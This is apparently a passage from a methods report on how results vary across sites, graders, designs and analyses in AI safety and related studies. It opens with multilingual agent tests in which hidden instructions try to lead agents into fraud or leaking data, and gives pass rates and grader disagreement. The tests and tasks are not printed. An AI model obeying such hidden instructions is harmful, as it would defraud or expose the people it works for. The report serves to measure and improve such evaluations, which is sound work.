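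The pass rate is hard to interpret because it combines safety with competence. Agents were marked as failing when a broken translated tool kept them from completing an ordinary task. But the Farsi team suspects that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions in Farsi only because they were not competent enough to follow them. The team expects safety in Farsi to get worse as the models' Farsi improves.

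On the 13 fraud tasks with a hidden instruction, Model A passed all 13 in Kiswahili, 4 in English and 1 in Mandarin. The pass rates alone cannot show whether the agent behaved differently in each language or graders scored similar behaviour differently. Agents sometimes treated a hidden instruction as ordinary text and ignored it, and graders may not have agreed on how to score this.

Several teams reported results for the same English tasks, but these did not always match. For Model B on the 25 ordinary tasks, the Japanese team reported a pass rate of 28% (7 passes) and the Australian team 12% (3 passes). The language and tasks were the same, so neither can explain the gap. The teams may have graded some outputs differently or treated technical failures differently.

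Two models, C and D, also graded the agents. They disagreed with the human graders more often than the model grader in the second exercise had, and usually more often about leaks than about fraud:

| Language | Fraud, C | Fraud, D | Leaks, C | Leaks, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
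| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

The Mandarin figures seem to include outputs that the human graders considered impossible to assess, which probably inflates them. The figures for Farsi and Telugu are less detailed. In Farsi, C disagreed with humans on 22% of outputs and D on 27%, while in Telugu both disagreed on 35% to 40%.

Model graders were usually more lenient than humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so it is hard to correct their errors with a single adjustment. In the Japanese team's English results for ordinary tasks, humans passed Model A 68% of the time and Model B 28%. A model grader passed them 68% and 72% of the time, which reversed the ranking. On leak tasks with a hidden instruction, the grader was far too strict, passing Model A 28% of the time when humans passed it 84%.

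### Measuring agreement

A disagreement rate is easy to understand but depends on how common each grade is. If 97% of responses are acceptable, two graders who each reject 3% at random will disagree only about 6% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same grades were shuffled at random among the responses. Alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. It works with more than two graders and with missing grades. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is good and anything below about 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

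Japan's institute published enough detail from the second exercise to calculate alpha for acceptability. A human and a model graded 400 Japanese responses from each of the two tested models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, human grader | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable, model grader | 41 | 11 |
| Disagreements | 40 (10%) | 19 (4.75%) |
| Alpha | 0.61 | 0.51 |

For Model 1, 122 of the 800 grades were "unacceptable", so two grades drawn at random would differ 25.9% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.259 = 0.61. Model 2 has a much lower disagreement rate, but its alpha is also lower because unacceptable responses were rare, so two grades drawn at random would differ less often.

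Alpha does not show which grader is stricter. In all 59 disagreements here, the model grader accepted an answer that the human grader rejected. The gap between the two tested models was 7.5 points under the model grader's verdicts and 12.75 points under the human graders' verdicts. Even these alphas may be too high, because the human graders could see the model grader's verdicts. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the model grader's verdicts off the main grading sheet.

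Graders also disagree in studies with participants. Akbulut and colleagues, whose manipulation experiments covered three countries, used a model to detect manipulative tactics in their AI's messages. They checked it against 5,401 crowdworker annotations of 499 messages, plus annotations from experts and the research team. Its accuracy was 0.948 on clear cases but 0.573 on hard ones, where chance would give 0.5. Agreement between experts, lay raters and the model was low. If people can't agree on what counts as manipulation, there is no firm standard for judging whether the model is wrong. The researchers used the grader only for conversations about policy, the only domain where they had validated it.

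### Separating the graders from the sites

Ratings of harm also vary with the rater's country. In the DICES dataset (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023), people in the US and India rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. For D3CODE (Davani and colleagues, 2024), over 4,000 people in 21 countries rated sentences for offensiveness. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and Davani and colleagues linked these differences to raters' moral values.

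If every site grades its own answers, such differences become part of the result:

reported gap between sites = gap in the answers + gap between the graders

More answers from each site won't separate the two terms. Cross-grading will. Each site contributes a random sample of its answers, and graders from every site score the whole sample without knowing where an answer came from. Suppose two red-teaming sites do this and find these attack success rates:

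| | Site A's graders | Site B's graders |
|---|---|---|
| Site A's answers | 30% | 42% |
| Site B's answers | 28% | 40% |

Both sets of graders give site A's answers a rate 2 points higher than site B's, but site B's graders are more generous by 12 points. With local grading, site A would therefore report 30% and site B 40%, and site B's attackers would appear better by 10 points.

If two sets of graders disagree on a fifth of the answers, 200 answers scored by both are enough to estimate the gap between them to within about 6 percentage points.

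Graders at different sites rarely differ only in strictness. If each site's graders prefer their own site's answers, no single correction for strictness will work. The graders may be recognising harms that outsiders miss, as could happen with the local thresholds in the 2024 Singapore challenge. In that case it makes sense to report both sets of grades.

Language differences make it harder for graders in different countries to score the same answers. A Kenyan grader can't score Korean answers without a translation, and the translation may change the grade. Bilingual graders reduce this problem. In the third exercise, Japan's institute graded both the English and the Japanese outputs, and it gave Model A a pass rate only about 4 points lower in Japanese. Because one institute graded both sets, a difference in strictness between national teams cannot explain that gap, although the same people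 may still read the two languages differently.

It might seem that grading matters only for outcome levels, because the same graders score the treated and control groups at each site. But grading errors also shrink treatment effects. If graders recognise a real success with probability s and a real failure with probability r, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by

s + r − 1.

Suppose AI adds 20 points to the success rate at two sites. If graders at the first site correctly grade 95% of successes and 95% of failures, that site will report a gain of 18 points. If graders at the second are right 75% of the time for each, it will report 10. AI would appear to help people more at the first site, although the sites differ only in how accurately they grade. A grader with 57.3% accuracy, again equal for successes and failures, would reduce a 20-point effect to about 3.

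## Psychology experiments repeated across laboratories, designs and analysts

Psychologists have run the same experiments at dozens of sites, which shows how much a treatment effect varies when little changes except the place and the people. In other projects, many teams chose their own design or analysis for a shared question, and the results varied far more. None of these projects tested AI, so we can only infer what they imply for AI studies.

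### How a multi-laboratory replication works

The organisers choose a published finding, often in discussion with the original researchers, and write one protocol with identical materials, translated where necessary. They register the plan before anyone collects data, which makes it hard to change the analysis later or to drop unwelcome results. Each laboratory then recruits its own participants and runs the experiment. The organisers pool the results, treating each laboratory's data as a separate small study, and publish them whatever the outcome.

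*Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) describes a much-cited experiment on "professor priming", in which a brief prompt about professors or soccer hooligans was supposed to affect people's scores on a trivia quiz. Twenty-three laboratories in 13 countries repeated it with 4,493 students. The professor group scored an average of only 0.14 percentage points higher. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects across laboratories (τ) was 0.9 points, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 2.5, so the true effect may not have differed between laboratories at all.

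*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples took part in each experiment. Fifteen of the findings replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

Heterogeneity was significant for 11 of the 28 effects, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Most of the 11 were among the largest effects. One effect had a τ above 0.20, and eight others had a τ near or slightly above 0.10. Task order and whether the experiment was run online or in a laboratory each explained very little of the variation. An exploratory comparison found little difference between samples from more and less Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic cultures. Effect sizes varied more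 between findings than between sites.

The team converted nearly all the effects to correlations, so those values of τ look smaller than they would in standard deviations. For two equal groups, a correlation of r corresponds to a difference of 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations. A τ of 0.10 therefore becomes about 0.20 standard deviations for a small effect and more for a large one. The "less is better" effect had an average correlation of 0.39, so its τ of 0.099 becomes about 0.25 standard deviations. By this conversion, at least five effects had a τ above 0.20 standard deviations.

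The practical importance of τ also depends on the average effect. The effect with the highest τ (0.25) concerned direction and socioeconomic status, and had an average correlation of 0.20. If the true effects were normally distributed, about a fifth of sites would have an effect in the opposite direction, so the average would be a poor guide to any particular site.

### Why larger effects vary more

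Olsson-Collentine and colleagues collected 68 meta-analyses from 13 multi-laboratory projects, including *Many Labs 2*. Heterogeneity was not significant in 48 of the 68. Larger effects varied more between laboratories. Across 43 effects measured in standard deviations, the correlation between the size of the average effect and τ was 0.77. Some of the largest effects came from "anchoring" experiments, in which people see a high or low number before estimating a quantity. Without these experiments, the correlation was still 0.74.

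A few of their results show the pattern and an exception:

| Effect | Sites | Average effect (standard deviations) | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, height of Everest | 36 | 2.41 | 0.69 | 91% |
| Anchoring, distance to New York | 36 | 1.21 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Sunk costs | 36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Money priming | 36 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Gain or loss framing | 36 | −0.66 | 0.00 | 0% |

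The simplest explanation for the pattern is that a treatment that does nothing has no effect for local conditions to strengthen or weaken. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues also give a statistical explanation, based on measurement error. An observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by a factor that depends on the reliability of the two measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

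Suppose measurement error multiplies the true correlation by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 at three sites. If the true correlation is 0.5 everywhere, the observed correlations will be 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. If the true correlation is 0.3, they will be 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24, which are closer together. If it is zero, they will all be zero, however much the sites' measures differ. Inaccurate grading shrinks the treatment effect in an AI study in the same way.

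The data contain little sign that averages near zero came from positive effects at some sites cancelling out negative effects at others. For the 22 effects measured in standard deviations whose average did not differ significantly from zero, the estimated τ averaged 0.018, and 14 of the estimates were exactly zero. However, *Many Labs 2* found one effect that was near zero on average but varied significantly between sites.

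### Why a non-significant test is weak evidence of sameness

The projects would often have missed small differences between laboratories, so the 48 non-significant results do not establish that most effects were the same everywhere. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues simulated each project and found that the heterogeneity test would detect a true I² of 25% in 43% of cases on average, and a true I² of 50% in 90%. With 96 people per laboratory, the median in their data, an I² of 25% corresponds to a τ of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the median effect in *Many Labs 2*.

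Based on these figures, about 39 of the 68 tests would be non-significant if every effect had a true I² of 25%, and about 65 would be if no effect varied. The actual number was 48, which suggests that some effects varied and others did not. The I² estimates also suggest that some effects varied, since 52 of the 68 were above zero and chance alone would produce about 32.

The confidence interval for τ is more informative than the test. For money priming, the estimate of τ was zero, with an interval from 0 to 0.11. Large differences between those 36 sites are therefore unlikely, but differences of 0.1 standard deviations are plausible.

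### The dispute about identical studies

McShane and colleagues argue that effects vary even when laboratories follow the same protocol, and that psychologists cannot avoid this variation. Their main evidence comes from the first Many Labs project, in which 6,344 people across 36 samples took part in 16 experiments through a web browser. Fourteen of the effects were clearly present, and all 14 had estimated heterogeneity above zero, with an average I² of 40%.

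They also cite a stricter test, based on the thousand participants who came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These participants took part on seven different days, and treating each day as a separate study gives seven almost identical replications of each effect. Heterogeneity was above zero for 9 of the 14 effects, and the average I² for those nine was 21%.

Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn (writing as Joe and Uri, 2019) disagree in *Heterogeneity Is Replicable*, a post on Data Colada, a research blog they co-write. Nobody disputes that results vary between studies that look different, but Simmons and Simonsohn argue that the evidence for variation between studies that look identical is very weak.

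To test this, they ran 50 versions of a classic experiment in which people match names to shapes. Each version paired a Dutch girl's name with a Dutch boy's name, and participants rated which name better suited a rounded shape. The effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.71 standard deviations, with an I² of 78%. Nearly two years later, Joe and Uri repeated all 50 versions. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.77, close to the 0.79 expected if each version had exactly the same true effect both times. This suggests that the effect varied widely across name pairs but hardly changed over time for any given pair.

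They also reanalysed the seven days of Mechanical Turk data. I² cannot be negative, so chance alone pushes its average above zero. They simulated data with no true differences between days and got an average I² of 24%, slightly above the 21% that McShane and colleagues considered evidence of heterogeneity.

Under the chi-squared distribution, seven groups with no true differences would give an I² above zero about 42% of the time, averaging about 29% in those cases. Chance would so produce about 6 values above zero among 14 effects, while the data contained 9. Counting the other five effects as zero, I² averaged 13.5%, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. The Mechanical Turk comparison is therefore not evidence that identical studies differ.

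The comparison between the 36 samples is much better evidence. With that many samples, chance alone would give an average I² of about 7%, far below the observed 40%. Joe and Uri's post does not discuss the 40% figure. They warn that unusual data can inflate I², but the inflation is probably not that large. In the reanalysis by Olsson-Collentine and colleagues, the intervals for 7 of the 14 effects excluded zero. "All 14" overstates the case slightly, because the estimate for gain or loss framing was 0.01%.

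Joe and Uri examine two other projects that McShane and colleagues cite. The five tests for heterogeneity in those projects gave P values of 0.045, 0.045, 0.056, 0.393 and 0.662, and Joe and Uri reasonably consider these unconvincing evidence of heterogeneity. But three of the five tests come from a project with only 12 laboratories, where the test would detect an I² of 25% only about a quarter of the time, so those results are weak evidence for either side.

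The name experiment used American participants from the same marketplace in both rounds, so it tested whether effects are stable over time, not whether they vary between laboratories or countries. The correlation is also somewhat uncertain because it is based on 50 pairs. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with effects having shifted between rounds with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

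McShane and colleagues also object to treating sameness as the default, since no two studies are identical. They are right that failing to reject sameness does not establish it. But assuming variation by default would not show how large the variation is, which is what matters in practice. Estimates of τ with their intervals show this better than either default.

David Kenny and Charles Judd, whose work Joe and Uri also criticised, agreed with them that there is little evidence of heterogeneity for effects near zero. But they consider the evidence considerably stronger for other effects, and the data from the 36 samples support that view. Repeating an experiment on the same kind of people seems to give much the same effect, while moving it to other laboratories noticeably changes some effects, especially large ones.

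### Forty-five designs for one question

In a multi-laboratory replication, every laboratory tests a hypothesis with the same materials. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the materials vary. They gave 15 research teams five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition. Up to 13 teams designed a study for each question, without seeing one another's work or knowing the original results. More than 15,000 participants were then randomly assigned to the teams' studies, so differences between participants could not explain differences in the results.

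For four of the five questions, some designs produced significant effects in one direction and others in the opposite direction. Even for the question with the narrowest range, estimates ran from −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. The teams' skill in designing materials explained practically none of the variation. Other scientists could predict to some extent which designs would give which results.

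Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, did the same with one question and more designs. Forty-five teams each designed an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and the organisers randomly divided 18,123 people among them. The designs show how much room such a question leaves:

- In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. Those in the competition group earned a bonus if they reported more than a rival, and the outcome was how much they exaggerated.
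- In another, people moved sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 players in the competition group. They then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.
- In a third, people encoded words, received symbolic medals for their rank in the competition group, and could then raise or lower other players' payments.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 standard deviations. But the true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the true effects were normally distributed, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs. The effect was significantly harmful at the 5% level in seven experiments and significantly beneficial in two.

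Huber and colleagues calculate that the result of one randomly chosen design would usually lie between −0.48 and 0.31. Even with unlimited participants, the range would be −0.42 to 0.25, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of design.

They could explain little of the variation. Each team rated ten other designs for quality before the data came in, and the ratings explained virtually none of it. Three features of the designs, such as whether winning the competition earned money, together explained 6.4%. Four designs had noticeably different dropout rates in their two groups, which may have inflated τ somewhat, but τ was still 0.153 after an adjustment for this.

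The breadth of the question probably increased the variation. A team asking whether competition increases cheating on self-reported puzzles would have had fewer design choices. But Huber and colleagues point out that researchers routinely use a single narrow design to draw conclusions about a broad question. AI researchers do the same when they ask whether a model helps novices with biology and then test the novices on one set of tasks.

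### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Results can also differ when different teams analyse the same data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models. When the models were weighted so that every team counted equally, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive, and the rest not significant.

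Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for a total of 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that it could not be tested with the data in 12. Researchers' expertise and prior beliefs were not significantly associated with their results.

Breznau and colleagues also recorded the teams' decisions about data and methods, and used 107 of them to try to explain the differences in results. Over 95% of the total variation remained unexplained, but a simulation in the same paper suggests that the results were not close to random. The researchers generated 2,304 models that differed only in 23 known decisions, so those decisions determined every difference in the models' results. Even so, the 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variation in a standard analysis, because the effect of each decision depended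 on the others. Even a complete list of the choices two teams made may therefore not explain why their results differ.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could use six measures of support for social policy and at least two of immigration. For example, immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. Engzell also objects that much of the variation was between models from the same team (teams submitted 17.5 models each on average), that most estimates were close to zero, and that the published study the teams started from had also mostly failed to support the hypothesis.

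Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis or replicate an earlier finding. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the objection about the size of the disagreement remains, because teams that had to estimate one precisely defined quantity would have had fewer ways to disagree.

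Randomized experiments probably leave less room for such disagreement. In the competition project, τ was 0.169 when the organisers analysed all 45 experiments in a standard way, and 0.185 when each team used its own planned analysis. The choice of analysis seems to have added little variation, although the two estimates are too imprecise to establish how much.

### Population, design and analysis compared

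Holzmeister and colleagues, whose division of heterogeneity into population, design and analysis appeared earlier, also estimated the size of each part from projects like these. Their main measure is H, the factor by which a study's standard error grows when it has to allow for heterogeneity:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

An H of 1 means no heterogeneity, and an H of 2 means that the standard error doubles.

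| What varied | Meta-analyses | Median H | Range of H | Median τ (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 | 0.06 (46 meta-analyses) |
| Design | 11 | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 | 0.23 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 | No common scale |

Heterogeneity on this scale makes a single significant result much less convincing. Suppose 30% of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, and each study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. With no heterogeneity, a hypothesis with a significant result has an 88.5% probability of being true. If H is 2, the probability that it holds on average across designs and analyses is 49.2%. This is because, with an H of 2, a test that ignores heterogeneity would give a significant result about a third of the time even if the average effect were zero.

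The table exaggerates the gap between population and design heterogeneity because H, like I², increases with the number of participants. The design projects had much larger samples than a typical Many Labs site, with about 400 people per design in the competition project. The medians of H would imply that design heterogeneity is about eight times as large as population heterogeneity relative to sampling error. The medians of τ, which do not depend on sample size in this way, differ by a factor of about four.

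The population figure is also low because many of the replicated effects were close to zero. Of the effects that were clearly present in the first Many Labs project, 13 can be expressed in standard deviations, and their median τ was 0.15, much closer to the 0.23 for designs. But these effects were large, so their median τ was only about 18% of the average effect, compared with almost 200% in the competition project. Moving one of these experiments to another site usually left the direction of the effect unchanged, while changing the design in the competition project often reversed it.

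The figures for design and analysis come from few projects. All 11 design estimates come from the two projects described above. The five analysis estimates come from three papers in which different analysts worked on the same data, so their results are not independent, although the random-effects model requires independence. One estimate of H fell from 12.69 to 2.72 when Holzmeister and colleagues removed two outliers.

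### Whether the sampled populations were too similar

Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, raise the more basic objection that any estimate of how much populations differ depends on which populations the researchers sample, and most Many Labs participants were students or online volunteers. The paper cites a study that tested several well-known effects on ten online samples and one laboratory sample and found much larger variation. Holzmeister and colleagues had already acknowledged that their samples came largely from Western universities.

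*Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed that study. H ranged from 1.0 to 3.2 across the five effects, and from 1.0 to 1.7 after excluding people who had failed an attention check, as the original plan required.

Part of that fall occurred because removing inattentive people reduced the number of participants from 6,438 to 4,037, and smaller samples lower H even if τ stays the same. For the framing effect, H fell from 3.0 to 1.6 across all 11 samples. If every sample shrank in the same proportion, the loss of participants alone would have lowered H only to about 2.5. The rest of the fall implies that τ decreased by about 40%, so inattention seems to have caused much of the apparent difference between populations.

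Samples with more people who don't read the instructions show smaller effects, probably because those people respond in the same way whichever group they are in. The three samples from one platform, Prolific, gave very similar results. The online samples came from English speakers in three rich countries, so the study cannot show how much effects differ between populations that are less alike.

Differences in participants' attention between sites matter for AI persuasion experiments, many of which recruit through online platforms. An AI would appear less persuasive in a country where participants paid less attention. Reporting attention-check results separately for each site would help to detect this.

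### What carries over to AI studies

Results in AI safety studies probably also vary more between designs than between sites, because the causes of this pattern are not specific to psychology. Two teams that test AI uplift with different tasks, control conditions and outcomes should expect their results to differ by more than those of two sites that share a protocol. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven persuasion studies that varied in design, and the published figures imply a τ of about 0.10 standard deviations. That is lower than in most of the psychology projects that varied the design, but τ is hard to estimate from seven studies.

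Larger effects probably also vary more between sites in AI studies, as they did in psychology. The psychological effects near zero hardly varied between sites, but some AI effects are large, such as the rise from about 5% to 17% in novices' accuracy on biology questions. If τ were again about 18% of the average effect, an AI effect of 0.5 standard deviations would have a τ of about 0.09, and most sites would have true effects between 0.32 and 0.68. This is only a rough starting point because no one has tested the 18% figure on AI studies.

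A more serious difference is that AI models change. Joe and Uri could repeat the same 50 experiments after two years because the names and shapes had not changed. An AI team may find that the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. Part of the apparent variation between sites is then variation in design.

Participants in misuse studies also differ from the students and online volunteers in most psychology projects. If the effect of AI on laboratory work depends heavily on what people already know, results will vary more between sites that recruit different kinds of novice than they did between the Many Labs sites. A strict recruitment test could instead make results vary less, because participants at different sites would be more alike than ordinary volunteers are.

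The Many Labs experiments were mostly short and left little for local staff to do, particularly when they ran in a web browser. Online persuasion experiments are similar, so the psychology figures are a reasonable first guess at the variation between sites that use the same model, prompts and control condition. Staff in an eight-week laboratory trial have many more chances to influence the outcome, for example through how they answer questions or enforce the rules, so field trials in schools and workplaces are a closer comparison.

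## Trials at several schools, firms and programme sites

Field trials in education, job training and business often last for months and depend on local staff, like a long uplift study. Researchers have run enough of them to measure how much a programme's effect varies between schools or training centres. A few recent trials tested AI tools at several schools, universities or firms. None concerned safety, but they are the closest evidence on how the effect of giving people AI varies between institutions.

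In a multisite trial, researchers randomize individuals within each site. A training programme with 30 centres might draw lots among the applicants at every centre, which lets researchers estimate a separate treatment effect for each one. Many trials, called cluster trials, instead randomize whole schools or classes. This is often easier to organize, and it stops treated students from sharing a tool with classmates in the control group. But a trial that randomizes whole schools cannot estimate the effect at any one school, because no school has both treated and untreated students to compare.

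### How much effects vary between programme sites

*How Much Do the Effects of Education and Training Programs Vary Across Sites?* (Weiss, Bloom and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 15 multisite trials of education and training programmes. Each trial had from about 1,400 to 69,000 participants and from 9 to almost 300 sites. The paper left out trials that randomized whole schools, for the reason just given. Its model let each site have its own outcome level, so differences in levels did not inflate τ, the spread of true effects.

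Some of their results are:

| Programme | Outcome | Average effect | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-school reading programme | Reading score | −0.02 standard deviations | 0.04 |
| Charter middle schools, first year | Reading score | −0.02 standard deviations | 0.15 |
| Charter middle schools, second year | Reading score | −0.07 standard deviations | 0.16 |
| Small high schools in New York | On track to graduate after one year | 10.3 points | 15.3 |
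| Small high schools in New York | Graduating on time | 6.7 points | 11.5 |

The amount of variation between sites also differed widely among other programmes. In Tennessee, τ was 0.26 standard deviations for the effect of smaller classes on maths scores. For a high-school reading course, it was 0.08 for comprehension and zero for vocabulary. Career Academies, which are small career-focused programmes within high schools, raised later earnings by $1,883 a year over the first four years of follow-up, with no clear sign that the effect varied between schools. However, that trial had only nine schools, so it could easily have missed some variation.

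The New York schools helped students on average, but if the true effects were normally distributed, about a quarter of the schools reduced the share of students on track to graduate. A student choosing among them would need estimates for individual schools.

The charter schools' average effect on reading was close to zero, yet a τ of 0.15 implies that some schools raised scores a good deal and others lowered them. In psychology, by contrast, effects near zero hardly varied between laboratories. The charter schools probably varied more because they are publicly funded but run themselves, so each can choose its own teaching methods and the treatment differs from school to school. An AI study that lets every site choose its own tools and tasks could produce the same pattern, and an average near zero would then be poor evidence that AI made no difference anywhere.

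Weiss and colleagues sort the causes of variation into the people a site serves, the context it works in, and the treatment contrast, which is the difference between the services people receive with the programme and without it. The contrast varies between sites according to

var(contrast) = var(with) + var(without) − 2 × cov(with, without).

If every site delivers the programme identically, the first and last terms are zero, but the contrast will still vary if the alternatives to the programme differ between sites. Control conditions in uplift studies can differ between sites in the same way.

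Weiss and colleagues expect effects to vary more between sites for intensive programmes, which change more of what participants experience, and less for programmes that prescribe in detail what staff should do. The evidence for the second idea is limited because only three of the studies involved a highly prescriptive programme. They also acknowledge that they formed some of their hypotheses after seeing the results.

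### Sites that volunteer first

Weiss and colleagues used the trials available to them, and those trials were run at sites that had agreed to take part. If sites that agree tend to have larger effects, even a trial with dozens of sites will overestimate the effect elsewhere.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyses 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million American households. The company Opower ran the trials with electricity utilities, sending households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten trials to predict the reports' effect at the next 101 sites, and the predictions were substantially too high.

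Allcott found several causes. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Utilities also started with households that used a lot of energy, and the effect fell as they extended the programme to others. He concludes that predictions can remain systematically biased "even after many replications".

A simple model shows how large the bias can be. Suppose an AI tool's true effect averages 0.20 standard deviations across all institutions, with a τ of 0.10, and the keenest tenth volunteer for a study. If keenness is normally distributed, the volunteers are on average 1.75 standard deviations keener than the typical institution. With a correlation of 0.5 between keenness and the effect, the study will overestimate the average by

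0.5 × 0.10 × 1.75 ≈ 0.09.

The average effect is therefore about 0.29 at the volunteer institutions and about 0.19 at the others. Recruiting more volunteers from the same tenth would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.29. The prediction interval has the same weakness, because it covers only new sites that resemble the volunteers. If the effect did not vary between institutions, τ and the bias would both be zero.

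Nobody has measured this bias in AI safety studies, and it could go in either direction. A university department that volunteers for an uplift study may have staff who know how to get good answers from a model, which would increase the effect. But its students may also use AI so routinely that the control group finds it hard to stop using it, which would reduce the effect.

### Seven microcredit trials

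Variation can also be overestimated when each study is small or noisy. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, pooled seven randomized trials of small loans to households. The trials' results seemed inconsistent, and economists disagreed about whether any one trial's results applied elsewhere.

Meager used a multilevel model, which pulls noisy estimates toward the overall mean, and found that about 60% of the apparent variation between the trials was sampling error (roughly equivalent to an I² of 40%). The remaining variation was moderate, and the average effect on household businesses and consumption was small or possibly negligible.

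Households that had already run a business saw larger effects, which also varied more between trials. Meager reports that economic features of the loan programmes predicted the differences between trials better than the way researchers ran the studies did. That seems to conflict with the psychology projects, where design mattered a great deal. However, seven studies are too few to separate many possible causes, as the meta-analysis of seven AI persuasion studies showed.

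### Coding assistants at three firms

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company. Each firm gave a random subset of its software developers early access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type. The estimated increases in completed tasks were:

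| Firm | Increase | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% |
| Anonymous firm | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% |

The three firms' estimates differ by less than chance alone would usually produce, although the third firm's is three times Accenture's. Cochran's Q is about 0.6, against an expected 2 if all three firms had the same true effect, so the estimate of τ is zero. Cui and colleagues nevertheless write in the journal version that "results vary across experiments".

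The assistant may still have helped more at some of the three firms than at others. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is most of the average effect, the usual test would detect the variation only about a fifth of the time. The combined sample includes 4,867 developers but provides only three data points for estimating variation between firms, and two of them are very imprecise.

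The three experiments fall somewhere between sites of one study and separate studies. They tested the same assistant, but according to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. MIT Sloan also reports that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it. A firm with many junior developers could therefore see a larger effect than one with mostly senior staff, even if both followed the same protocol.

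### AI tutors in schools and universities

Four trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors or other AI teaching tools:

- In Sierra Leone, teachers in half of 48 maths classrooms were asked to use Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations among 1,763 students. The classrooms were in 12 schools in one district, according to Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.
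- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions over two years. Students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about as much as from Khan Academy without AI.
- At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, randomized 30 instructors who taught 2,379 students. Access to an AI study assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in sections of the same course. Across all courses the fall was 0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level.
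- At 19 universities, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. Classes chosen at random introduced the tools immediately, and the others waited at least a term. Supervised exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis by student and 0.26 in the analysis by class.

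All four trials took place in several schools or classes, but none was the kind of multisite trial that Weiss and colleagues require, because they randomized groups rather than individual students. This makes it hard to measure how much the effect varied between sites within each trial.

The result from Sierra Leone has a P value of 0.029, which implies a standard error of about 0.12. If all 12 schools had both kinds of classroom and contributed equally, the standard error for one school would be about 0.12 × √12, or 0.41. Estimates for individual schools could easily range from −0.5 to 1.1 even if Gemini helped equally in all of them. In Tennessee, the researchers randomized grades within schools. A school's own result would compare, say, its seventh grade with its sixth and eighth, so it would combine the effect of the AI with any other difference between those grades.

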